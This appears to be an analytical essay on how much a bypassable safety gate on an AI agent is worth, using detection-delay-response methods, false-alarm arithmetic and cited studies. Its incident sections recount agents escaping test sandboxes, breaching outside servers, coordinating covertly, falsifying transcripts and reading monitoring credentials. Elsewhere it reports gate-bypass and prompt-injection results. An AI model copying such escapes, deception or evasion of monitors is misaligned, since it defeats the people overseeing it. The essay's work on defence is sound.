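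Faster thinking speeds up physical processes the least. An AI can write a laboratory protocol in seconds that would take an expert several hours, but the experiment itself takes just as long. Payments have no such built-in delay, so the firm would have to create one. Suppose the bank agrees to hold any website payment to a new recipient for ten days. With the AI working ten times faster on everything, the website route takes 14 days instead of four. Stealing the key, at nine days, is then the quickest way round the cap, and the cap cuts completed attempts by 18% instead of 3%.

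That figure is probably too high, because waiting is much easier than working. Many fraudsters would rather work for four days and wait for ten than work for nine. A fraudster can also start frauds against a hundred firms on the same day and wait for all of them at once. The hold helps the firm more by giving the accountant ten days to see the payment and cancel it than by deterring fraud.

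## Whether the warning comes in time

The bank's ten-day hold saves the firm's money only if the accountant notices the payment and cancels it within the ten days. Other warnings also have to come in time. A fraudster who avoids the payment tool may well look suspicious, as the gate's defenders say, but the firm still loses its million if nobody notices until the money is gone.

People who protect nuclear sites aim for *timely detection*, which means noticing an attempt while the intruder still faces a delay longer than the defenders' response time.

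### Why the clock starts at the alarm

Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008) explains the method to people who guard laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Sandia, which works for the US nuclear security agency, divides protection into detection, delay and response. Detection means discovering an unauthorised act, and includes passing the alarm to a control room and checking that it is real. Delay means slowing the intruder down. Response means getting guards to the right place to stop the intruder.

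The defenders have to finish their part before the intruder does, so Sandia's test is

detection + assessment + response < delay remaining after detection.

A barrier's delay counts only after the alarm, because the guards don't set out until then. An intruder nobody has noticed can work on a wall all night. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, warns that someone can eventually get through any barrier undetected. It calls what follows the alarm a "time race" between the intruder and the guards.

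Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, gives the general rule that a layer's delay counts only if detection comes before the intruder breaches that layer. For example, manufacturers sell safes with ratings in minutes of resistance to tools. Suppose a thief attacks a 30-minute safe and the police take 20 minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds when the thief first touches the safe, the police arrive with ten minutes to spare. If it sounds only when the door opens, the 30 minutes of resistance don't help the police arrive in time.

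The previous section's calculation instead valued the cap by counting the fraudsters who would give up because the detour took ten more days, whether or not anybody was watching. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia and wrote a standard book on protecting buildings, warns against relying on that effect. She told Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that deterrence is a psychological tool and that some intruders are too motivated or too disturbed to respond to it. She also points out that if a thief sees a camera and robs a shop down the street instead, one owner is spared but society is no safer.

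The military handbook is slightly more favorable to deterrence. According to the handbook, cheap measures such as alarms and barred windows may deter casual thieves, but deterring dedicated ones may take a full system of detection, delay and response. So the ten extra days may deter an opportunist even if nobody is watching, but they help against a patient fraudster only if the firm finds out before they run out.

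### The last useful alarm

Suppose an intruder must get past a fence, a door and a vault, each with a sensor. The fence sensor has a 0.3 chance of detecting the intruder, who would then need 90 more minutes to finish. The door sensor has a 0.5 chance, with 70 minutes left, and the vault sensor has a 0.9 chance, with 20 minutes left.

If the guards need 60 minutes to check an alarm and arrive, only an alarm from the fence or the door can bring them in time. The intruder gets past both undetected with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the chance of interruption is 0.65. The vault sensor is the best detector of the three, but guards responding to its alarm will arrive 40 minutes late.

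The door is the *critical detection point*, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. MacDonald, Clements and colleagues call it the critical response point in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*. If the guards could respond in 15 minutes, this point would move to the vault, and the chance of interruption would rise to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.965.

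The table compares some ways to spend money on this site, starting from the 60-minute response:

| Change | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Make the vault sensor perfect | 0.65 |
| Add 45 minutes of delay before the fence | 0.65 |
| Double the fence sensor's chance to 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Add 45 minutes of delay inside the vault | 0.965 |
| Cut the response to 15 minutes | 0.965 |

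A 45-minute delay is very valuable inside the vault but worthless in front of the fence, where the intruder hasn't been detected yet. This is why Sandia recommends early detection and late delay. Similarly, an ungated route that takes a long time to find provides no useful delay unless something reveals the search.

If the intruder moves ten times faster, the times left are nine, seven and two minutes, and guards who need 15 or 60 minutes have no chance of interrupting. The chance returns to 0.65 only if guards arrive in less than seven minutes. Speeding up the intruder therefore reduces the chance of interruption more than it reduced deterrence, where a detour that took a tenth of the time still deterred a few fraudsters.

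The example makes several generous assumptions. It treats the sensors as independent, but an intruder who cuts the power may disable all three. It also calculates only the chance of interruption. If the guards win four times in five once they arrive, the chance that they stop the theft is 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52. Finally, it assumes that the intruder keeps the same pace after the alarm. In MacDonald and colleagues' simulation, the intruder moves by stealth until somebody notices and then switches to speed. If a thief in a hurry could get from the door to the vault's contents in 50 minutes instead of 70, the door alarm would come too late, and the chance of interruption would fall to 0.3.

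MacDonald and colleagues adapted timely detection to attacks that combine break-ins with computer intrusions. One of their targets was a switch in an electrical substation, which an intruder could open by hand or through a computer. The method's logic still applied, but they report that comparable data for computer safeguards are not widely available, whereas engineers have tested how long fences and locks hold and how often sensors detect an intruder. Anyone who applies the method to a gate on an AI agent has to measure or guess most of the numbers.

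### The payment cap against the clock

On the website route, the firm might get three warnings. Some fraudsters will try the payment tool first, and the cap will block the payment and log it. Suppose the chance of this is 0.3, with all 40 days of the website route still ahead. The employee the fraudster is trying to persuade has a 0.5 chance of reporting the approach, with 15 days left. Finally, the firm's daily comparison of the bank's list with the tool's log has a 0.99 chance of finding the payment, but by then the money has gone.

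If the firm needs two days to investigate a warning and block the fraud, the refused payment and the employee's report come in time, but the comparison is too late. The chance of interruption is then 0.65, the same as at the vault. If the bank holds website payments to new recipients for ten days, the comparison finds the payment with at least nine days left, so all three warnings come in time.

| | No hold | Ten-day hold |
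|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 65% | 99.7% |
| Ten times faster | 30% | 99.7% |
| Ten times faster, and never tries the tool | 0% | 99.5% |

At ten times the speed and without the hold, the employee's report leaves only a day and a half, which is too short, but the refused payment still leaves four days. With the hold, the report leaves eleven and a half days, which is long enough. A well-informed fraudster doesn't try the tool at all, so without the hold the firm gets no useful warning. The hold works in every row because the bank sets its length and a faster AI can't shorten it.

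The gate itself gives a warning when it refuses a payment. This is the earliest warning in the list and is easy to record, but it comes only from fraudsters who don't know about the cap or don't expect it to work. To get a warning about the others, a firm has to monitor the route they use to get around the cap.

When no warning can come in time, Garcia advises moving the asset. A shop that can't delay a burglar until the police arrive can empty its till at night. Likewise, the firm could keep only a week's supplier payments in the account that the website can reach. A fraud might still succeed unnoticed, but it couldn't take a million euros.

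### What to do with a flagged run

Those percentages assume that the firm acts on every warning. Whether it can afford to depends on how many of the warnings are false.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent a million times, and one run in 10,000 is harmful. Harmful runs take the ungated route one time in five. Honest runs do so one time in 1,000, perhaps because the payment tool is down. The company flags every run that takes the ungated route.

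The flagged runs include 20 of the 100 harmful runs and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. A flagged run is therefore harmful with probability 20/1,020, or about 2%. Taking the detour is strong evidence of harm, since a harmful run is 200 times as likely to do it as an honest one, but harmful runs are so rare that about 98% of the flags are false alarms.

This rules out any drastic automatic response, such as closing a customer's account or accusing an employee. The flag is still worth acting on, because a 2% chance of losing a million euros is an expected loss of 20,000 euros. The sensible response is to hold the run's actions, have somebody look at them, and release them if they are harmless, which is cheap and easy to undo. The company pauses 51 runs for each harmful one it catches, so if a pause costs 200 euros, the policy pays for itself when a harmful run would do more than about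 10,200 euros of damage.

Pausing a run before anyone has checked the alarm also helps with timing. In Sandia's test, time spent assessing an alarm uses up the remaining delay. If the system pauses the run as soon as it raises the alarm, the reviewer can take an hour without giving the agent another hour to work. This only helps if the pause comes before the harmful action is complete, because pausing an agent after its payment has settled doesn't bring the money back.

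Somebody still has to review 1,020 flags, which takes 170 hours at ten minutes each, or eight and a half hours for each harmful run. Sandia notes that guards who check alarms in person can tolerate only a low rate of nuisance alarms, and Garcia says most responses are to nuisance alarms. Reviewers who see 50 harmless cases for every harmful one may start approving by habit. If they stopped 13.6% of the harmful runs, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, they would catch fewer than three of the 20.

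Reducing honest detours does the most to improve the flags:

| Honest runs that take the ungated route | Honest runs flagged | Harmful runs flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

If one honest run in 1,000 took the ungated route, only 9% of the flagged runs would be harmful, even if every harmful run took that route too. Making honest detours ten times rarer would raise that percentage more than having every harmful run take the ungated route. So the company should repair the payment tool quickly when it breaks. It should also avoid a gate that refuses so much honest work that people get used to going round it, because that makes harmful detours harder to find.

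The company can use a second sign to filter the flags before a person reviews them. Suppose 80% of harmful detours pay a recipient the company has never paid before, and only 5% of honest detours do. If the company sent only those runs to a reviewer, the reviewer would see 16 harmful runs and about 50 honest ones, so nearly one in four would be harmful. However, four of the 20 flagged harmful runs would get through without review. The other 80 harmful runs never took the ungated route, so the company would have to find them another way.

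### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents bypassed controls in several real systems, and the dates show how long people took to notice and act.

In the largest case, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July.

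By that measure, the warning came far too late. But OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

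On 5 July, with six days left, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. This time responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline the same day and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been running for less than two days, agents reached the internet again by a new route.

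Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. In Sandia's terms, detection and delay were both adequate on 27 June, since staff had two weeks for a response that took them less than a day once they made it. The failure was in assessment, and Sandia's course teaches that "Detection without assessment is not detection".

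The false-alarm problem helps explain the decision on 27 June. The test was supposed to make agents attack software, so staff could expect most strange traffic from it to be harmless. A large share of honest runs in such a test are bound to look suspicious, so staff can learn very little from a sensor that works well elsewhere.

OpenAI's staff did take the next warning seriously, but the agents acted faster than the responders. The alert came just after noon UTC on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes later, agents still running in OpenAI's systems had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring. In the first hours of 20 July, responders were shutting down what the agents had created.

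OpenAI has since changed its rules and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If staff had kept to both limits on 19 July, they would have paused the agents by about one o'clock, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

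OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging how a new system would have handled an incident the company had already studied in detail. A day is enough only if staff act on the alert, and in June they had two weeks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on a six-day visit to OpenAI by two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined it within a few hours. The bypass was fast, with less than three days between the first message and the attack,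 but it involved a lot of messaging.

The agents tried to hide some of what they did. They wrongly believed that the software scoring their test would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even small falsifications are a reason to keep records where the agent can't alter them. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about compromise recording supported the same precaution fifty years earlier.

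METR's evidence also has limits. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine how OpenAI had responded to the earlier alerts or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Its data was missing a small fraction of the agents' activity. Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though it says they are often unreliable.

### The Medicare portal and the network filter

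The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Documents the government later tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show where the delays occurred.

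OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the breach, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first looked at the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported the incident to Australia's signals directorate the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

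The breach happened between about four and five in the morning, and a response would have needed to be nearly immediate. A person was unlikely to manage that, though an automatic pause might have. The earliest warning available was the agent's earlier failed attempt to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, which may have left very little time to respond.

Some of the later delay was avoidable. OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before it told anyone in the Australian government, and it then used a slow channel, an email to a general inbox. Services Australia hadn't detected the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

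A warning after 84 days couldn't undo the access, but it let Services Australia repair a weakness that somebody with worse intentions could have used. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If the agent had reached them, an earlier warning could have given patients more time to protect themselves against fraud.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run, which was supposed to have no live internet access, got past a network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. This time the monitoring raised an alert the same day, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

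OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. The agent did no reported damage beyond the questions it sent, so OpenAI learned about a gap in its filter with little reported harm. But two and a half hours is five times the half hour that OpenAI's August report gives staff to show that a severe alert is false, and nearly as long as the agents took on 19 July to get from the first alert to the stored secrets. A filter that agents can bypass is much less worrying when the stop button works.

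Faster responses are possible. On 28 July, security monitoring at AISI detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model, which was using outside accounts and services that AISI hadn't authorised. According to OpenAI's account of tests by outside organisations, AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. That hour doesn't include any time between the first unauthorised step and the alarm, but the response was quick enough that the activity seems to have had little effect.

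These cases support the claim that a detour leaves signs. The network controls had blocked one of the agents before they got to Hugging Face, and the agent in September was also refused when it first tried to contact the chatbot directly. In both cases, a log of refused attempts would have contained an early clue. But honest agents get refused too, so the clue would have helped only if staff could tell it apart from the other refusals.

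The cases give much less support to the claim that people act on the signs in time. In May and June the delay gave staff enough time to act, but they didn't. On 19 July it was too short. On 20 September staff responded slowly, which would have mattered if the agent's behaviour had been less mild.

None of these systems had a formally verified gate. A proof covering the relevant software might have closed some of the routes the agents took, so the incidents don't show how quickly an agent would get round a verified gate. They are better evidence about the monitors and staff behind a gate, because a proof wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June or made anyone read the Services Australia inbox sooner.

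The record also leaves out every bypass that nobody noticed. The Medicare breach would probably still be missing from it if OpenAI hadn't gone back through its old runs, and few organisations are able or willing to do that. Bypasses that a monitor stops within a minute are often missing too, because they rarely make the news. The average delay in the published cases could therefore be longer or shorter than the average for all bypasses.

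## What a bypassable gate is worth in numbers

The cap prevents mistakes, deters some fraudsters and makes others easier to catch. To add these effects together, the firm has to know who causes its losses, because the cap stops nearly all of a confused agent's mistakes but almost no thefts by a capable AI trying to get around it.

The table compares two firms with the same cap. All the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The 28% and 3% come from the earlier estimates for fraudsters working at human speed and at ten times that speed, and the other two percentages in that column are guesses. *Expected loss* means the average loss per year, with rare disasters counted in proportion to their probability.

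| Source of loss | Share of this loss that the cap prevents | Share of an ordinary firm's expected loss | Share of a targeted firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errors | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| Opportunists | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Determined people | 28% | 20% | 25% |
| Capable AI looking for a way round | 3% | 10% | 60% |

For the ordinary firm, the cap removes 0.95 × 40 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.28 × 20 + 0.03 × 10, or about 62% of the expected loss. The same calculation with the targeted firm's mix of threats gives about 20%. Improving the cap to stop every agent error would remove another two percentage points of the ordinary firm's expected loss and a quarter of a point of the targeted firm's. The mix of threats therefore affects how much loss the cap removes much more than the quality of the gate does.

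Warning helps the targeted firm more. With the cap in place, determined people still cause 18 points of its loss (72% of 25). If the firm interrupts 65% of their remaining attempts, the chance calculated for the website route, it saves another 11.7 points, which raises its total saving from about 20% to 31%. The ordinary firm's saving rises from 62% to 71%. The extra saving counts towards the cap only because the cap pushed the fraudsters onto a route where an employee might report them.

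### Who causes the losses

The mix of threats is the most important input, and there is little good evidence about it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents. In 72 of the cases analysed, an agent's action had caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was usually doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

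This suggests that most firms are closer to the ordinary firm. But an agent can also look for a way round a gate when nobody has attacked it. In 10 of the 72 cases, the main cause was the agent going beyond the scope of its task.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found a more even split in a broader catalogue of 487 records, in which 87 failures without an adversary and 92 attacks led to real harm. The catalogue includes cases in which an attacker targeted an AI system or a person acted on its output.

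Kumar and colleagues warn that such counts aren't failure rates, because they depend on what people disclose and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The counts don't measure shares of the money lost either, since one million-euro theft costs as much as a thousand mistakes of 1,000 euros. The catalogue's data on financial losses was too patchy to analyse. A firm would do better to start from its own records and add an estimate for thefts that haven't happened yet.

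Some evidence supports the assumption that gates work less well against people who adapt to them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents as simulations and ran five AI models through them. With checks such as approved lists and spending caps in place, the agents caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or 4%. When the researchers rewrote scenarios to get round the checks, the agents caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions, or 28%. They rewrote only some of the scenarios, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

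A firm should also compare the gate with the cheapest alternative, which is often to tell the agent the rules. In tests reported in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5% of test episodes when it didn't know the policy and in 14.8% when it did. A separate AI model trained to judge proposed calls let through 8.2%. That is 92% fewer than for the uninformed agent and 44% fewer than for the informed one. If the firm has already told its agent the rules, it should credit the gate with the smaller reduction.

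### How much extra exposure cancels the gain

A gate can lead the firm to trust its agent with more, and the extra exposure may cancel the benefit. If the gate removes a share V of the expected loss and the firm then increases the agent's exposure by a share g, the loss becomes (1 − V)(1 + g) times what it was. The firm is back where it started when

g = 1/(1 − V) − 1.

The ordinary firm can increase exposure by 162% before the cap stops being worthwhile, but the targeted firm can increase it by only 24%, or 45% if it also gets the warning. The formula assumes that every kind of loss grows in proportion to exposure.

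A rise of 24% is plausible. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code's auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. More code changes don't necessarily mean more exposure, and people who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. But if exposure did rise by 25%, the ordinary firm would still lose less than half of what it lost before, while the targeted firm would lose about 0.6% more.

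Slightly higher total losses can still be a good bargain if the extra work is worth more than the extra loss. The formula only shows when a firm can no longer claim the gate has made it safer.

### Wrongly blocked work, delay and upkeep

Gates differ widely in how much legitimate work they stop. Anthropic's auto mode classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reviews them. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

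Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, using the filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action and wrongly block about 810 more harmless ones, or roughly 780 wrong blocks for each extra catch. If a wrong block costs ten cents because the agent tries again, the filter alone is better whenever a dangerous action would do more than about 78 euros of damage. If a wrong block costs 20 euros because it stops an overnight job until somebody comes in, the threshold is about 15,600 euros.

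A gate usually adds less delay if it is ordinary software than if it calls another AI model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a gate that checks actions against formal rules. In customer-service tests, FORGE typically decided in less than a thousandth of a second and raised average running time by less than 7%. The gate in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which calls another AI model, added 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model, though it cost less than two cents.

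Upkeep is harder to measure. Somebody has to write the rules, check that they match the firm's policy and revise them when the policy changes. FORGE can use an AI model to translate written policies into formal rules, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so people still have to check it.

Suppose each firm expects to lose 100,000 euros a year without the cap, its agent makes 20,000 payments a year, each wrong block costs 20 euros and upkeep costs 9,000 euros a year. If 0.4% of payments are wrongly blocked, the cap costs 10,600 euros a year and both firms save money overall. If 8.5% are wrongly blocked, it costs 43,000 euros a year. The ordinary firm still saves about 19,000 euros a year overall, but the targeted firm is about 23,000 euros worse off.

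### When a gate helps the agent finish its task

Gates don't always reduce how much work an agent completes. The best evidence is a July 2026 study, *Reason Less, Verify More*, which tested gates on 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The airline's tools would carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy prohibited. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and report success, with no sign of a mistake. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures were silent in this way.

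The researchers added four gates, including one on cancellations and one on baggage changes. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, and attempted each task five times with the gates and five times without. The benchmark measured success by the final state of the records.

With the gates, the agent succeeded on 105 of 250 attempts (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%) without them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment with 15 fresh attempts per task produced almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of the tasks with the gates and 8% without them.

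The gates helped because a forbidden change permanently damages the records, while after a refusal the agent has a reason and can try again. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose by 19 points. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five points, which could be chance.

Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which refused 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage gate refused 42, only two of them correctly, and removing it raised the success rate by three points. Both gates are deterministic, so they always give the same answer to the same request, but this did not make the baggage gate accurate.

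The study has several limits:

- The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks.
- A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval almost reaches zero.
- In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, gates didn't help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a programming error in the gates, and the fall could be chance.
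- The refusal message may have helped the agent as much as the refusal did.

FORGE produced a similar gain with three more capable models on the same airline tasks, from 74.7% to 81.5%. But it did much worse on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. When the agent simply saw the user's request repeated, it completed 83.7% of its ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. When FORGE also checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its details came from, the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time. A stricter rule, which banned consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, lowered task completion by another 29 points, to 33.2%, and attack success by another 0.3 points, to 0.6%.

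The airline gates forbid actions that would have ruined the task anyway, while the AgentDojo rules also forbid actions the task needs. A firm can therefore expect a gate to gain at least as much completed work as it loses when breaking the rule would also mean failing the task, as with overpaying a supplier.

### Where to spend the next month of work

Suppose both firms have the cap and take two days to respond to a warning. Together, the cap and the warning then remove 71% and 31% of the firms' losses, respectively. The table shows what each firm would gain from one more project.

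| Next project | Loss removed, ordinary firm | Loss removed, targeted firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 31.3% |
| Prove the cap's code correct, which stops the remaining agent errors | 73.3% | 31.5% |
| Get the bank to refuse website payments | 75.0% | 43.1% |
| Respond in one day instead of two | 76.1% | 60.4% |

Proving the cap correct helps least, because hardly any of the remaining loss comes through the tool. The estimate of its benefit is also too high, since a proof can't stop errors that the rule allows.

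Closing the website stops 86% of determined people and 18% of capable AIs, as calculated earlier, because stealing the key is then the only way left to bypass the gate. The calculation assumes that the firm gets no warning of the theft.

The faster response helps because an employee's report gives the firm only a day and a half to act when the AI works ten times faster than a person. A two-day response is too slow, but a one-day response stops the half of the AI's attempts that employees report. If the AI worked twice as fast again, the firm would have only 18 hours, and a one-day response would stop none of the attempts. The bank's ten-day hold would not lose its effect in this way if the AI worked faster.

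The rankings depend on invented numbers, but some firms have gained a lot from looking for holes. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never seen.

Sometimes a small change to what the gate checks is enough to repair it. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a user approves a tool and its supplier then changes the tool's description. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the gate identified the approved tool by name, and in none of 16 when the gate instead checked a fingerprint of the description at every call.

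A proof is a better investment after the firm moves the cap to the bank account itself, because a flaw in the check may then be the cheapest way to steal the money.

### Bypasses nobody knows about

If determined people and capable AIs both find an unknown bypass that is as quick as forging invoices was before the cap, the cap gives no protection against them. Its overall value then falls from 62% to 56% for the ordinary firm and from 20% to 11% for the targeted firm. The ordinary firm loses little because most of the cap's value comes from agents and people who aren't looking for a bypass.

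Agents can also bypass a gate by accident, which hurts the ordinary firm more. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 253 actions, in tasks whose scope or risk the user had left unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. The tasks were ambiguous on purpose, so 81% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. An AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking.

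BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 142 actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside a project, because users can review and reverse them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* names these edits as a major reason for the misses. If the same share of the ordinary firm's agent errors bypassed the cap, the cap would remove 48% of the firm's losses instead of 62%.

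A gate can also be bypassed if it lets requests through when it crashes. The airline gates do this because the researchers didn't want faulty gates to block legitimate work. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a payment cap should refuse requests when it crashes, since otherwise anyone who can crash it can get past it.

### Average losses and the worst case

Expected loss can fall much more than the chance of the worst loss. Suppose the ordinary firm expects to lose 100,000 euros a year, and that determined people and capable AIs always steal a million euros when they succeed. They cause 30% of the expected loss, so the firm has about a 3% chance per year of losing a million, which could bankrupt it. The cap removes 62% of the expected loss but reduces that chance by only a fifth, to about 2.4%.

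A firm that could survive the theft can reasonably go by the average. A firm that couldn't should spend its next euro on limiting the size of the loss, for example by keeping less money in the account. Limiting the size matters even more when the harm is irreversible and falls on other people, because a good average doesn't compensate those who are harmed.

Clymer and colleagues cover part of this gap in their example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In it, a company claims that expected harm stays below a threshold. The company must also estimate how far the risk could rise in the next month if its safeguards suddenly stopped working, and show that it would correct the problem before the risk crossed the threshold. For a gate with known bypasses, this is better than promising only a low average, because it includes a deadline for the response.

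### How to word a partial guarantee

A claim about a bypassable gate should first state what the gate controls and what its guarantee depends on. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate before taking effect and the facts the gate uses are accurate. Its developers make no guarantees about behaviour outside the channels they have connected to the gate.

When a claim includes a measurement, the reader needs to know which cases the measurement covers. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate with a warning that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of important systems. It also says the 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks shouldn't be taken as the rate in real use.

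Ray proposes a minimum standard for such reports. The developer should state which rules the gate enforces and what information it trusts. The report should give the number of violations the gate misses and the amount of legitimate work it blocks at the setting in use, and identify the cases the developer used to choose that setting. It should also say how much an attacker could worsen the results and whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it. If the agent can see this, the developer should run it both with and without the gate.

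A perfect test score also needs a margin of error. If a gate has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. That is 20% after 15 tests and 11% after 30. To claim a rate below 1%, the firm needs about 380 tests without a failure, and even then the claim covers only attempts like those tested. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, no agent caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm its actions. But that user approved only what the task required and never got tired, unlike the testers who let most dangerous commands through.

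The firm with the payment cap could tell its insurer:

> The payment tool cannot send more than 5,000 euros in a day if its clock and its record of payments are correct. The limit does not cover payments made on the bank's website or with a stolen key. In 20 staged frauds on the website, we stopped 13 before the money left, so the true share we would stop is probably between 43% and 82%. We have not tested against an AI attacker. We repeat these tests every six months and whenever we give the agent a new tool.
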